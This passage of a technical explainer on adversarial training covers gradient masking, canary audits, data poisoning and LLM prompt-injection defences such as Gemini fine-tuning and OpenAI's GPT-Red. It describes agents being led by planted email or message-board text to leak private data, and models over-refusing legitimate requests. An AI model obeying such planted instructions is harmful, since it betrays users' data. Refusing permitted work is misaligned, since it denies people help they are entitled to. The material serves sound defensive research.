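A defence can happen to block every attack in a fixed set and still be vulnerable to others, so researchers also use adaptive attacks, which they design after studying how a particular defence works. RobustBench lists each model's AutoAttack result next to the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for it.

MeanSparse, a 2024 method, is the most instructive example of a difference between the two columns. It adds an operation to an already trained network that removes small variations in the network's internal signals, on the theory that attacks depend on them. Added to the best CIFAR-10 model, it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%. When attackers replaced the operation with a smooth substitute to compute gradients, accuracy fell to 73.1%, slightly below that of the model without MeanSparse, so the whole apparent gain came from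 masking. The same happened with a second CIFAR-10 model and a CIFAR-100 model.

The "ensemble everything everywhere" defence failed more severely when an adaptive attack cut its robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The defence combines predictions from several resolutions of an image and several layers of a network. It had done well under AutoAttack, and the changes needed to fool it looked meaningful to people, which is an informal sign that a model is truly robust.

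Designing such an attack takes expert time, which may be why many defences are never tested against one. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether AI models can design these attacks. Four AI set-ups each reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 0.5% or less on one defence written as a teaching exercise, but none succeeded against a group of defences built to obscure their gradients. The newest model in those results was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so current models would probably break more defences.

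### Signs of gradient masking

Several cheap checks can reveal masking before anyone designs an adaptive attack. A robustness claim deserves suspicion if

- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although it has less information. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) detected masking in two defences this way;
- examples made on another model work better than a direct attack. One of those two defences, SODEF, modifies an existing robust network. It scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, but examples transferred from the original network brought it down to 64.2%;
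- one large gradient step breaks more images than many small ones, or random noise breaks images that PGD cannot;
- more steps or more random starts keep lowering the figure. Extra effort cost SODEF about nine points and most other defences in the same test very little;
- robust accuracy stays well above zero at very large budgets. At 32/255 an attacker can change a pixel by an eighth of its range, and the accuracy of sound defences falls almost to zero;
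- plots of the loss around an image are jagged, or flat with sudden cliffs;
- the defence contains rounding, randomness or an optimisation loop. RobustBench normally refuses such defences unless they come with a proof.

Passing all these checks proves little. The ensemble defence had good results under AutoAttack and plausible-looking adversarial examples, and still relied on masking.

### Smallest changes and robustness curves

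Robust accuracy measured at one perturbation budget also doesn't show how the model behaves at others. Minimum-perturbation attacks such as FAB show this by searching for the smallest change to each image that flips its predicted label.

Suppose a model misclassifies one of ten test images, and the smallest changes that make it misclassify the other nine are 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 15 levels per pixel. Its clean accuracy is 90%. If an attacker has a budget of 4 levels, meaning each pixel can change by at most that much, the model still classifies seven images correctly, so its robust accuracy is 70%. With a budget of 8 levels it is 40%, and with 15 it is zero. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives a robustness curve.

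Two models with 40% accuracy under attack at 8/255 can have very different accuracy curves at smaller changes. One might lose most of its accuracy at one or two levels, which would matter to a hospital facing an attacker who wants to be as inconspicuous as possible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* reports results at 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels for this reason, but most papers report only 8. Each point on the curve is still an upper bound on accuracy under attack, because an attack can miss a smaller change that would have worked.

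### Planting canaries in the training data

Averages over a test set can also hide a model's weakest spots. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) look for these spots by planting mislabelled images in the training data. They took the idea from audits of differentially private training, where researchers plant unusual records, called canaries, and test how well an attacker can detect them.

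The audit starts with a reference model trained on the original data. For each training image, the auditor finds the highest-scoring wrong class, the runner-up, and computes the margin m by which the correct class beats it. The images are then ranked by

m − r · (sum of the absolute values of m's gradient).

This is the calculation from the linear example, with the gradient in place of the weights. A low score suggests that the image lies near a boundary. The auditor relabels the lowest-scoring 1% of images (500 on CIFAR-10) with their runner-up classes, then trains a new model with the defence under test. Some of these relabelled images, or canaries, fail because the model predicts the true label anyway. For the rest, the auditor uses a 20-step PGD attack to try to return the model's prediction to the true label, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

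Jung and Szyller tested PGD training, TRADES, and MART, a variant that gives more weight to images the model gets wrong. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defence | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) | Success rate of ordinary attack | Canaries learned | Learned canaries pushed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
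| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

Canaries also flipped under smaller changes than ordinary images did. With PGD training, 61% of the canaries the model had learned flipped back at half the budget. When the auditors twice moved the TRADES canaries closer to the boundary and retrained the model, the share that flipped back rose from 64% to 74%.

The contrast between 91% and 37% overstates the weakness, though, because an ordinary attack has to move the model's prediction away from the label that similar training images support, whereas the attack on a canary moves it towards that label. The difference between the defences is also less clear than the last column suggests, because that column compares different sets of images. TRADES learned nearly all its canaries, while PGD training learned only two-thirds. As a share of all 500 canaries, the attack pushed back about 61% for PGD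 training, 71% for MART and 63% for TRADES.

The audit does detect how weakly the model protects a label it has merely memorised. Ordinary tests miss this because they average over images from outside the training set. The result fits Lee and colleagues' finding that adversarial training memorises its hardest examples. The audit's main practical limit is that it requires control of the training data and at least one full training run. A hospital could use it to compare training methods, but not to check a finished model from a supplier.

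The audit also covered two certified defences. No attack succeeded within a certified radius, but the radii were smaller for canaries than for ordinary images. With randomised smoothing, the average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.45 for ordinary images and 0.06 for canaries.

### The best current figures

RobustBench reports the following records. The last column gives the highest accuracy of any ordinary model, as collected by Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*.

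| Images and budget (ℓ∞) | Best robust accuracy | Same model's clean accuracy | Network | Best ordinary clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% | WideResNet-94-16 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.7% | 75.2% | WideResNet-70-16 | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 59.7% | 78.6% | Swin-L | 91.0% |

The CIFAR-10 network has 94 layers, each 16 times the standard width, and was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the original 50,000. The CIFAR-100 network used 50 million synthetic images. ImageNet models rarely use extra data, and Bunzel counts only one among 30 that does. The leading models have changed little recently, and the newest in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024.

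RobustBench does not list every strong result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. This took a model with a billion parameters and a billion training images, compared with about 1.3 million in the standard ImageNet training set.

How much clean accuracy these models lose depends on which ordinary model they are compared with. The best robust CIFAR-10 model is one percentage point less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network that RobustBench uses as a reference, but that network is far smaller and was trained without extra data. The robust model misclassifies 6.3% of clean images, more than twelve times the best ordinary model's 0.5%.

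Bunzel tried to isolate the effect of adversarial training by comparing each robust model with an ordinary one of the same design. Where exact matches existed, the robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include many older models. Blending a robust network with an ordinary one recovers some accuracy. MixedNUTS, one such blend, reaches 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images, but its robust accuracy is four points below the record.

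### What more computing power would buy

Most of the rise from 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10 came with larger networks and more data, though data quality mattered as well as quantity. A 2021 model trained on 100 million synthetic images reached 63.4%. Two years later, a network of the same size reached 67.3% with only 20 million from a better image generator.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the current record holder. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), they fitted formulas for how robust accuracy grows with model size, data and data quality. The formulas predict slow growth and then a plateau at about 90%. To investigate why, they showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because the attack had altered roughly a tenth of the images so much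 that the original label no longer fitted. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, changing every pixel by 8 levels can evidently make one object look like something else.

The human test was small, but if the estimate is right, the model is about 16 points behind people rather than 26. Closing that gap by scale alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. A million chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 32 years.

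Other scaling studies also find steady progress, but it requires large increases in resources. In *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, ten times more data reduced the success rate of attacks by about 3% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by about 13%. Those attacks were black-box changes and image corruptions, so the figures do not apply to PGD. For language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports that attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did from adversarial training, in every model studied. Larger models might eventually reverse this.

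### The exponential misalignment account

Salvatore and colleagues suggest why scale helps so slowly. They consider the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class, say "cat", with more than 90% confidence. People would call only a tiny fraction of possible images cats, and photographs of cats vary in relatively few ways. If the network's set is vastly larger, nearly every image is close to one in the set, so an attacker needs to make only a small change to get it classified as a cat.

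To measure the set, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident that it showed a cat. They repeated this many times and calculated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ),

where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. It equals 1 if all variation lies in a single direction, and the total number of directions if the variation is spread evenly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Photographs of one class had a participation ratio of about 10. For an ordinary network's set it was about 3,060, so the set extends in nearly every possible direction. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the researchers call the mismatch exponential misalignment.

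They also analysed a simplified case in which the set is an ellipsoid and the starting image is random. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072, the expected squared distance from the image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50. Two random images are about 512 apart on the same scale.

If the account is correct, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and images should lie further from those sets. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The sets of the most robust network still had a participation ratio of about 250, 25 times that of real photographs. For most classes, the images that these networks confidently recognised looked like noise to people. In the few classes with the lowest dimensions, some looked like horses, dogs or deer.

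This evidence is correlational, and nobody has yet trained a network to have low-dimensional sets and shown that it becomes robust as a result. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the pattern, because robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident about test images they classify correctly, so fewer images of any kind reach 90%. In a separate study, Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models on 105 benchmarks and found only a weak overall correlation between alignment with human vision and robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their benchmarks measure how closely a model's behaviour and internal signals match those of people, not the size of its classes, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

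### Comparison with certified defences

A certified defence gives a proved lower bound on robust accuracy. The only certified model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table uses CROWN-IBP, a method that calculates how far any permitted change to an input could move the network's outputs. The model's proved robust accuracy is 32.2% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.6%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. For the record holder, AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 73.7%, but there is no proved lower bound.

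This certainty comes with much lower accuracy. The CROWN-IBP model classifies only 44.7% of clean images correctly, which is below the record holder's accuracy under attack. Network size explains only part of the difference. With a ResNet-18, Jung and Szyller certified 25.8% of images at 8/255 using CROWN-IBP, while the same network trained with PGD classified 49.4% correctly under a PGD attack.

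Certified defences do better with small ℓ2 budgets. In the same study, randomised smoothing certified 66.1% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, with 74.4% clean accuracy. On RobustBench, an adversarially trained network of similar size scores 67.7% at twice that budget, with 88.7% clean accuracy.

Adversarial training therefore still leads on measured robustness at these budgets. The ten highest CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench all use it or build on a network trained with it. The benchmark's rules favour it somewhat by excluding most defences with randomness or optimisation loops, such as diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each input before classifying it. But *Auto-ART* reports gradient masking in diffusion purification too, so the benchmark is probably not leaving out a better defence. For an organisation that needs a guarantee for each image, a certified defence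 is the better choice despite its lower scores.

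## Which malicious inputs does it fail to stop?

Adversarial training protects a model against the kind of change its training attack makes. It may also help against other changes, but only testing can confirm this. The training attack searches only the ball around each image, so resisting changes outside the ball does not lower the training loss.

### Changes outside the ball

The simplest way to exceed the limit used in training is to make the same kind of change larger. A model trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel usually has almost no accuracy left at 32/255. Training against larger changes is possible but harder, and in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests PGD training was much less robust at 16/255 than at 8/255.

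An attacker can also change fewer pixels by much more. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift all of them by 8 levels. The straight-line (ℓ2) length of that change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, so training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 never includes it. But an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can shift a single value by 127 levels, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A model trained with either budget is therefore not trained on some of the changes the other allows.

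Patches and movements can change pixel values even more. In a 224 by 224 X-ray, a patch of 22 by 22 pixels covers about 1% of the image. An attacker could turn black pixels inside the patch white, a change of 255 levels where the ball allows 8. Shifting the whole image sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge just as much, although a radiologist would see the same chest. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) lists many other changes that researchers have studied, including colour shifts, JPEG compression, weather effects and changes measured by how different two images look to people.

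Some natural disturbances stay within the limit on pixel changes. For example, a model that withstands the worst change of up to 8 levels per pixel will also withstand random noise of that size. Making the whole picture 20 levels brighter exceeds that limit.

Researchers have built defences against several of these changes, such as patches, adversarial clothing, geometric distortions and objects that block part of the view. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), these defences generally exploit some property of the particular change and do not carry over to other kinds of natural variation. They share this weakness with PGD training, which also protects against a specific set of changes.

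*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains models against one attack, a form of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget, and tests them on 23 kinds of change to the input across six data sets. Twelve of these come from running AutoAttack's four attacks under three measures of distance, with budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1. The ℓ1 measure adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a budget of 75 allows an attacker to turn 75 values from black to white. The other eleven are common corruptions such as snow, blur, noise, low contrast and pixelation. A headline robust accuracy measures accuracy under only one of these conditions. A hospital whose scanners produce blurred or badly exposed images would have to test for blur and exposure separately.

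### Training on several kinds of change

A model can be trained against several attacks instead of one. This broadens its protection but also has a drawback, and a linear classifier shows why. Suppose the classifier receives an input with the values (0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and the correct label +1. One attacker can change every value slightly, while another can change only one value, but by more. The table gives the smallest change each attacker needs to reduce the classifier's total to zero.

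| Weights | Total | Change to every value | Change to one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.40 | 0.35 | 1.40 |
| (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

The first classifier ignores three of the values, so small changes to them do no harm, but one large change to the remaining value is enough to fool it. The second spreads its weight evenly, so a single change does little damage, but small changes to all the values add up. If the first attacker has a budget of 0.4 and the second a budget of 0.6, only the third classifier withstands both, though it is less robust than the first against small changes everywhere and than the second against a single large one.

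Experiments with images gave similar results. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a PGD attack that combines ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes lowered robust accuracy. The models were also tested against the combined attack, so some of the drop comes from the harder test rather than the training.

The defender may not need to cover every measure separately. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries* cites a result by Croce and Hein that a certificate against both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes also yields one for every measure in between, including ℓ2. But this result applies to certified defences and does not cover patches or rotations.

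More fundamentally, most methods of this kind assume the defender knows all the attacks in advance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries* drops this assumption and proposes further training whenever a new attack appears. Adversarial training suits this approach because the trainer can simply add the new attack to the training loop. However, the model remains exposed to each new attack from its first use until the defender learns of it and retrains.

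### Gaps between classes

A model can also be much more robust on some classes than on others, even against the attack used in training. Duddu and colleagues cite studies in which adversarially trained models were less robust on classes with few training images. Models also tend to memorise rare examples instead of learning general features. Using canaries, Jung and Szyller showed that adversarial training can protect a memorised label only weakly.

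An average can hide a gap in robustness between classes. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test X-rays show common conditions and 50 show a rare disease. If robust accuracy is 60% on the common conditions and 10% on the rare disease, the overall figure is 57.5%. A hospital that saw only this figure would not know that the model misclassifies 90% of attacked images of the rare disease.

Some improvements to adversarial training might widen the gap in robustness between common and rare classes. Lee and colleagues raised average robustness by softening the labels of the hardest training images. If many of those images came from rare classes, the model would learn even less about those classes. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so results on it cannot show whether this happens. A hospital would have to check the model's robustness for each diagnosis separately.

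### Poisoned training data

A defender may run adversarial training on images that an attacker has already altered. One type of poisoning makes a small change to every training image so that the trained model does badly on clean images. Data owners sometimes do this to make the photographs they publish useless for training. Researchers call the result unlearnable data.

Ordinary adversarial examples, which the hostile client in Usynin and colleagues' study used, work very well as poisoned training data. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports that they did more damage than any existing method designed for poisoning. Models trained on them could not correctly classify the clean originals of their training images. Random noise did not have this effect. An adversarial version of a cat photograph contains features that a model associates with another class, such as dogs, so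 training on it with the label "cat" is much like training on a mislabelled image.

Adversarial training also pairs adversarial examples with correct labels, but it recomputes the examples against the model's current weights each time. As soon as the model begins to rely on a fragile feature, the attack can reverse it. A poisoner computes the examples only once, using another model, so the planted features stay the same throughout training and the new model can learn them as a reliable sign of the label.

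For the same reason, adversarial training blunts many poisons. Duddu and colleagues explain that it makes a model learn stable features, while many poisons manipulate fragile ones. There is also a simple argument from the size of the ball. Let x be a clean image and x_p its poisoned version, and suppose the poisoner changed it by no more than the training budget r. Then x lies inside the ball around x_p, and

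L(f(x), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(f(x_p + δ), y).

Adversarial training reduces the right-hand side. If that side gets close to zero, the loss on the clean image must also be close to zero, even though the model never trained on that image. Researchers therefore long believed that a poison could hardly harm an adversarially trained model unless the poison's budget was larger than the training budget.

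Wen and colleagues showed that altered training images can defeat adversarial training. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes their method, EntF, which makes different classes share features in the network's internal representation. One version moves each image's features away from the centre of its own class, and the other moves them towards the centre of the nearest other class. The worst-case loss on the altered images is still an upper limit on the loss on clean images, but this only helps the defender if training can make the worst-case loss small. When two classes overlap, no decision boundary can keep every image and all its permitted perturbations on the correct side, so the worst-case loss stays high and no longer guarantees a low loss on clean images.

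Standard adversarial training only prepares a model for inputs altered at test time. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts it to defend against poisoning by exposing the model to poisoned examples during training, and reports success against several poisoning attacks on image classifiers.

Duddu and colleagues also warn that poisoned examples are harder to notice in rare classes, and that larger models memorise them more easily, which matters because adversarial training needs large models.

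### Why the inner problem is harder for text

Language models face attacks that have no close equivalent in image classification. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives harmful help it should refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, but an attacker has put instructions in text that the model reads. For example, an AI agent asked to summarise an email might obey an instruction in it to forward private messages to a stranger.

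PGD cannot search for such text directly, because it relies on many small adjustments and text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) with no intermediate values between them. Trying every possibility is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 strings of 20 tokens.

The ball of allowed changes around an input is also hard to define for text. Counting altered tokens is a poor measure of distance, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. In a prompt injection, the attacker can write the whole email and does not need to keep changes small. Researchers therefore limit which parts of the input the attacker controls instead of how much the attacker can change them.

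Automated attacks on text can work despite these difficulties, but they are slow. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the most efficient attack used 2,160 queries to find its best malicious text against Google's Gemini 2.5, and another needed more than 125,000 in one test on Gemini 2.0. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps per image. The comparison is not exact, because one successful text can work in many conversations, but running such a search at every training step would take a great deal of computation.

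### Training on embeddings and activations

One way round the problem is to attack the numbers into which a language model converts its text. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attack can change these numbers gradually and follow the gradient, as it would with pixels. If E(x) stands for the embeddings of a prompt x and y for a safe response, the inner problem is again to

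maximise L(f(E(x) + δ), y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

Shi and colleagues summarise a 2024 method of this kind by Xhonneux and colleagues, which combines two losses. The first trains the model to respond safely when an attack has altered the embeddings of a harmful request. The second trains it on ordinary useful tasks, because a model could minimise the first loss by refusing every request. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the resulting robustness can transfer to attacks made of real text.

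Robustness to perturbed embeddings is not guaranteed to transfer to real attacks. Most points in the embedding space do not correspond to any token, so the model is trained on inputs that no user could type. A real attack may use completely different words and lie far outside the ball of perturbations used in training. The method therefore depends on the model learning something more general about harmful requests than the training objective requires.

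Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in the same year, makes the changes deeper in the network, to the activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. A malicious input has to affect these numbers to change the model's answer. By attacking them directly, the trainer hopes to prepare the model for failures that nobody has yet found an input to trigger, including unknown attacks and backdoors. This method comes closest to removing the need to know the attack in advance, but the trainer still has to choose which layers to attack and how large the changes may be.

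### Fine-tuning Gemini against prompt injection

Developers can also train on real malicious text. In adversarial fine-tuning, they take a model that already has general abilities and train it further on attacks paired with good responses. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) reports such experiments with GPT-3 models from 2022, in which the more sophisticated models were easier to attack.

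Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind also noticed that Gemini models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack, since the planted text is itself an instruction. They tested whether an attacker could make Gemini send out private information, such as a passport number, through an email or calendar function. An attack counted as successful only if the model made a valid call to the function with the correct private data. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of three automated attacks succeeded in more than 70% of test cases in every setting. Finding a highly successful attack text cost less than $10.

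To prepare the next version, they built a training set in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations that involved many different tools and invented private data.
2. They ran their automated attacks on these conversations and kept thousands of malicious texts that worked.
3. For each one, they generated a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the planted instruction. A filter removed responses that still tried to obey the attacker.

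Gemini 2.5 was then trained on these examples, and also with reinforcement learning. The training set included the email function but not the calendar function, so the calendar results show whether the training carried over to an unfamiliar tool. In the table, TAP and Actor-Critic search for natural-language text, while Beam Search searches for effective strings of random tokens. All three attacks were run afresh against each model.

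| Function | Attack | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Attacks with random tokens almost stopped working, even on the calendar function, but the best natural-language attack on that function worked almost as well as before. The table probably does not isolate the effect of the fine-tuning, because the two models also differ in other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability partly offset the gains against natural-language attacks.

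Testing only with old attacks would have made the defence look much stronger. When Shi and colleagues reused 1,799 prompts with malicious texts prepared for Gemini 2.0, the attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the fine-tuning had included none of the five tools involved. As with image defences, only an attack adapted to the new model revealed how much weakness remained.

In the hardest test, a simple external defence stopped more attacks than adversarial training did. Shi and colleagues added a warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information. TAP succeeded against the calendar function in 10.8% of cases on Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% on Gemini 2.5 with the training alone, and 6.2% with both. However, the warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

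Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects against known attacks. It may also help against others, but the size of that benefit is unknown. Even their calendar test, which used an unfamiliar tool, relied on familiar attack methods, so it did not measure protection against new ones.

### Training with an automated attacker

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) takes the idea further by also training the attacker, a language model that learns to write prompt injections. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever it caused a real failure in one of a group of defending models. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and still completing their original task. As they improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. This is structured much like PGD training, with a learned attacker in place of the gradient steps.

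The resulting attacker found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases on scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. It also achieved all three of its goals against a working vending machine run by an AI agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the malicious instruction comes from the user. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct attacks, Sol failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. Indirect attacks, which are hidden in material that an agent reads, worked more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives their average success rates as 3.77% against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another version of GPT-5.6.

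These results come from testing against the same attacker that supplied the training data, much like testing a PGD-trained image model against PGD. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, continued the same training on a larger scale. It also had an outside test, for which the security firm Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results for Anthropic's models from a Gray Swan test.

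| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks, per attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |

The attack success rate against GPT-6 Astra fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level with the familiar attacker, but only to about a third with the outside attacks. The two measures differ, so the ratios are only a rough guide, but they fit the pattern we would expect if training helps most against the attacks it uses. The Gray Swan attacks were a fixed set from earlier in 2026, and an attacker who adapted them to GPT-6 Astra might succeed more often, as happened when attacks were adapted to Gemini 2.5.

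Other evidence suggests that the protection extends to new attackers. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, half of the fixed prompts came from an attacking model whose output had not been used in training, and GPT-6 Astra still refused at high rates. It also did better than earlier models against attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from those used in training. It ran both tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products.

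Claude Opus 5 has the lowest Gray Swan figure in the table. Anthropic's July 2026 system card reports that the model's largest safety gains were in resistance to prompt injection. No attacks succeeded in the 129 scenarios of Anthropic's own browser test. These results do not show how much adversarial training contributed, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways. The two companies' figures may come from different versions of Gray Swan's test, so they do not show which company's training works better.

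### Unfamiliar attacks on agents

An agent can resist one kind of planted instruction and still obey another. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, whose messages contained instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, although it had resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's direct attacks. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in normal use. GPT-6 Astra read or used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

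Results also vary with the agent's setting. VentureBeat reported that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the chance within 200 attempts was 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would have a 99% chance of succeeding within 24 attempts. The much slower rise suggests that some scenarios are easy to attack and others are very hard. An average hides this variation, as it does differences between image classes.

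Some attacks plant false information instead of openly telling the agent to abandon the user's task, so the agent pursues the right goal in a harmful way. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) compares attacks on different beliefs of an agent while keeping the harmful outcome the same. Without added defences, attacks on the agent's belief about its objective, which most resemble open instructions, succeeded 15.0% of the time on average. Attacks on three other kinds of belief succeeded between 18.6% and 21.2% of the time. A model trained only to ignore planted commands would probably still accept false information.

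Defences outside the model do not need to recognise every malicious text, but some interfere with ordinary work. In the same benchmark, a system called CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks to 1.3%, but its agents completed only 13.3% of tasks when there was no attack. DRIFT-isolation allowed 6.6% of attacks to succeed and kept 98.0% of tasks working. *Beyond Instruction Override* also explains that limiting an agent's choice of tools rarely helps here, because the tampered action uses a tool the task needs, with the wrong details filled in.

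### Over-refusal

A model could score well on all these tests by refusing anything that looks slightly suspicious. Developers measure this problem as over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. It is the counterpart of lost clean accuracy in an image classifier.

Several earlier studies found that adversarial fine-tuning made language models slightly less useful. Shi and colleagues saw no noticeable loss in Gemini 2.5, which scored as well as other leading models on LMArena, a public leaderboard. But LMArena measures general quality and could easily miss a tendency to refuse one unusual type of request. OpenAI tested for over-refusal directly and found that GPT-5.6's training had not increased it. GPT-6 Astra refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and handled harmful ones more safely. Part of the reason may be that training rewarded the defenders for finishing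 their original task, which they could not do by simply refusing.

Other models have not improved at both refusing malicious requests and accepting legitimate ones. In Anthropic's June 2026 tests, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, it refused malicious requests much more reliably but also turned down more legitimate ones. In Anthropic's September tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave poor answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

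## Does it make it easier to tell whose data a model was trained on?

In most published tests, membership inference works better against adversarially trained models than against ordinary ones. How much better depends mainly on how well the model's robustness carries over from its training images to new images.

### Guessing from confidence

The simple attack that looks for a low loss can use the model's confidence in the correct label instead, because the usual training loss is the negative logarithm of this confidence. The attacker guesses that an example was in the training data (a "member") if the confidence is above a threshold τ. The attacker can choose τ using a shadow model, which they train themselves on similar data and whose members they therefore know.

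Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, designed a variant for robust models. The attacker first runs PGD on the record, within roughly the budget used in training, and then applies the threshold to the altered copy:

guess "member" if f(x + δ) gives label y a confidence of at least τ, where δ is the change PGD finds with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

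Suppose a model's confidence is 98% on both a training X-ray and a new one, so no threshold can separate them. A PGD attack might lower it to 95% on the training X-ray, because the model was trained to resist this attack on that image, and to 40% on the new one. Any threshold between 40% and 95% would then separate the two.

Song and colleagues tested their attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. They also report the attack's advantage, which is twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 50%, so guessing scores 0% and a perfect attack scores 100%. They chose the best threshold for each model, which favours the attacker somewhat.

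### Six defences on three data sets

The three data sets were Yale Face (1,900 training photographs of 38 people), Fashion-MNIST (60,000 small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for Yale Face and CIFAR-10, and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST. The three empirical defences were PGD training, TRADES, and distributional adversarial training, which penalises large changes instead of forbidding them. The table gives the accuracy of the better of the two attacks.

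| Training | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
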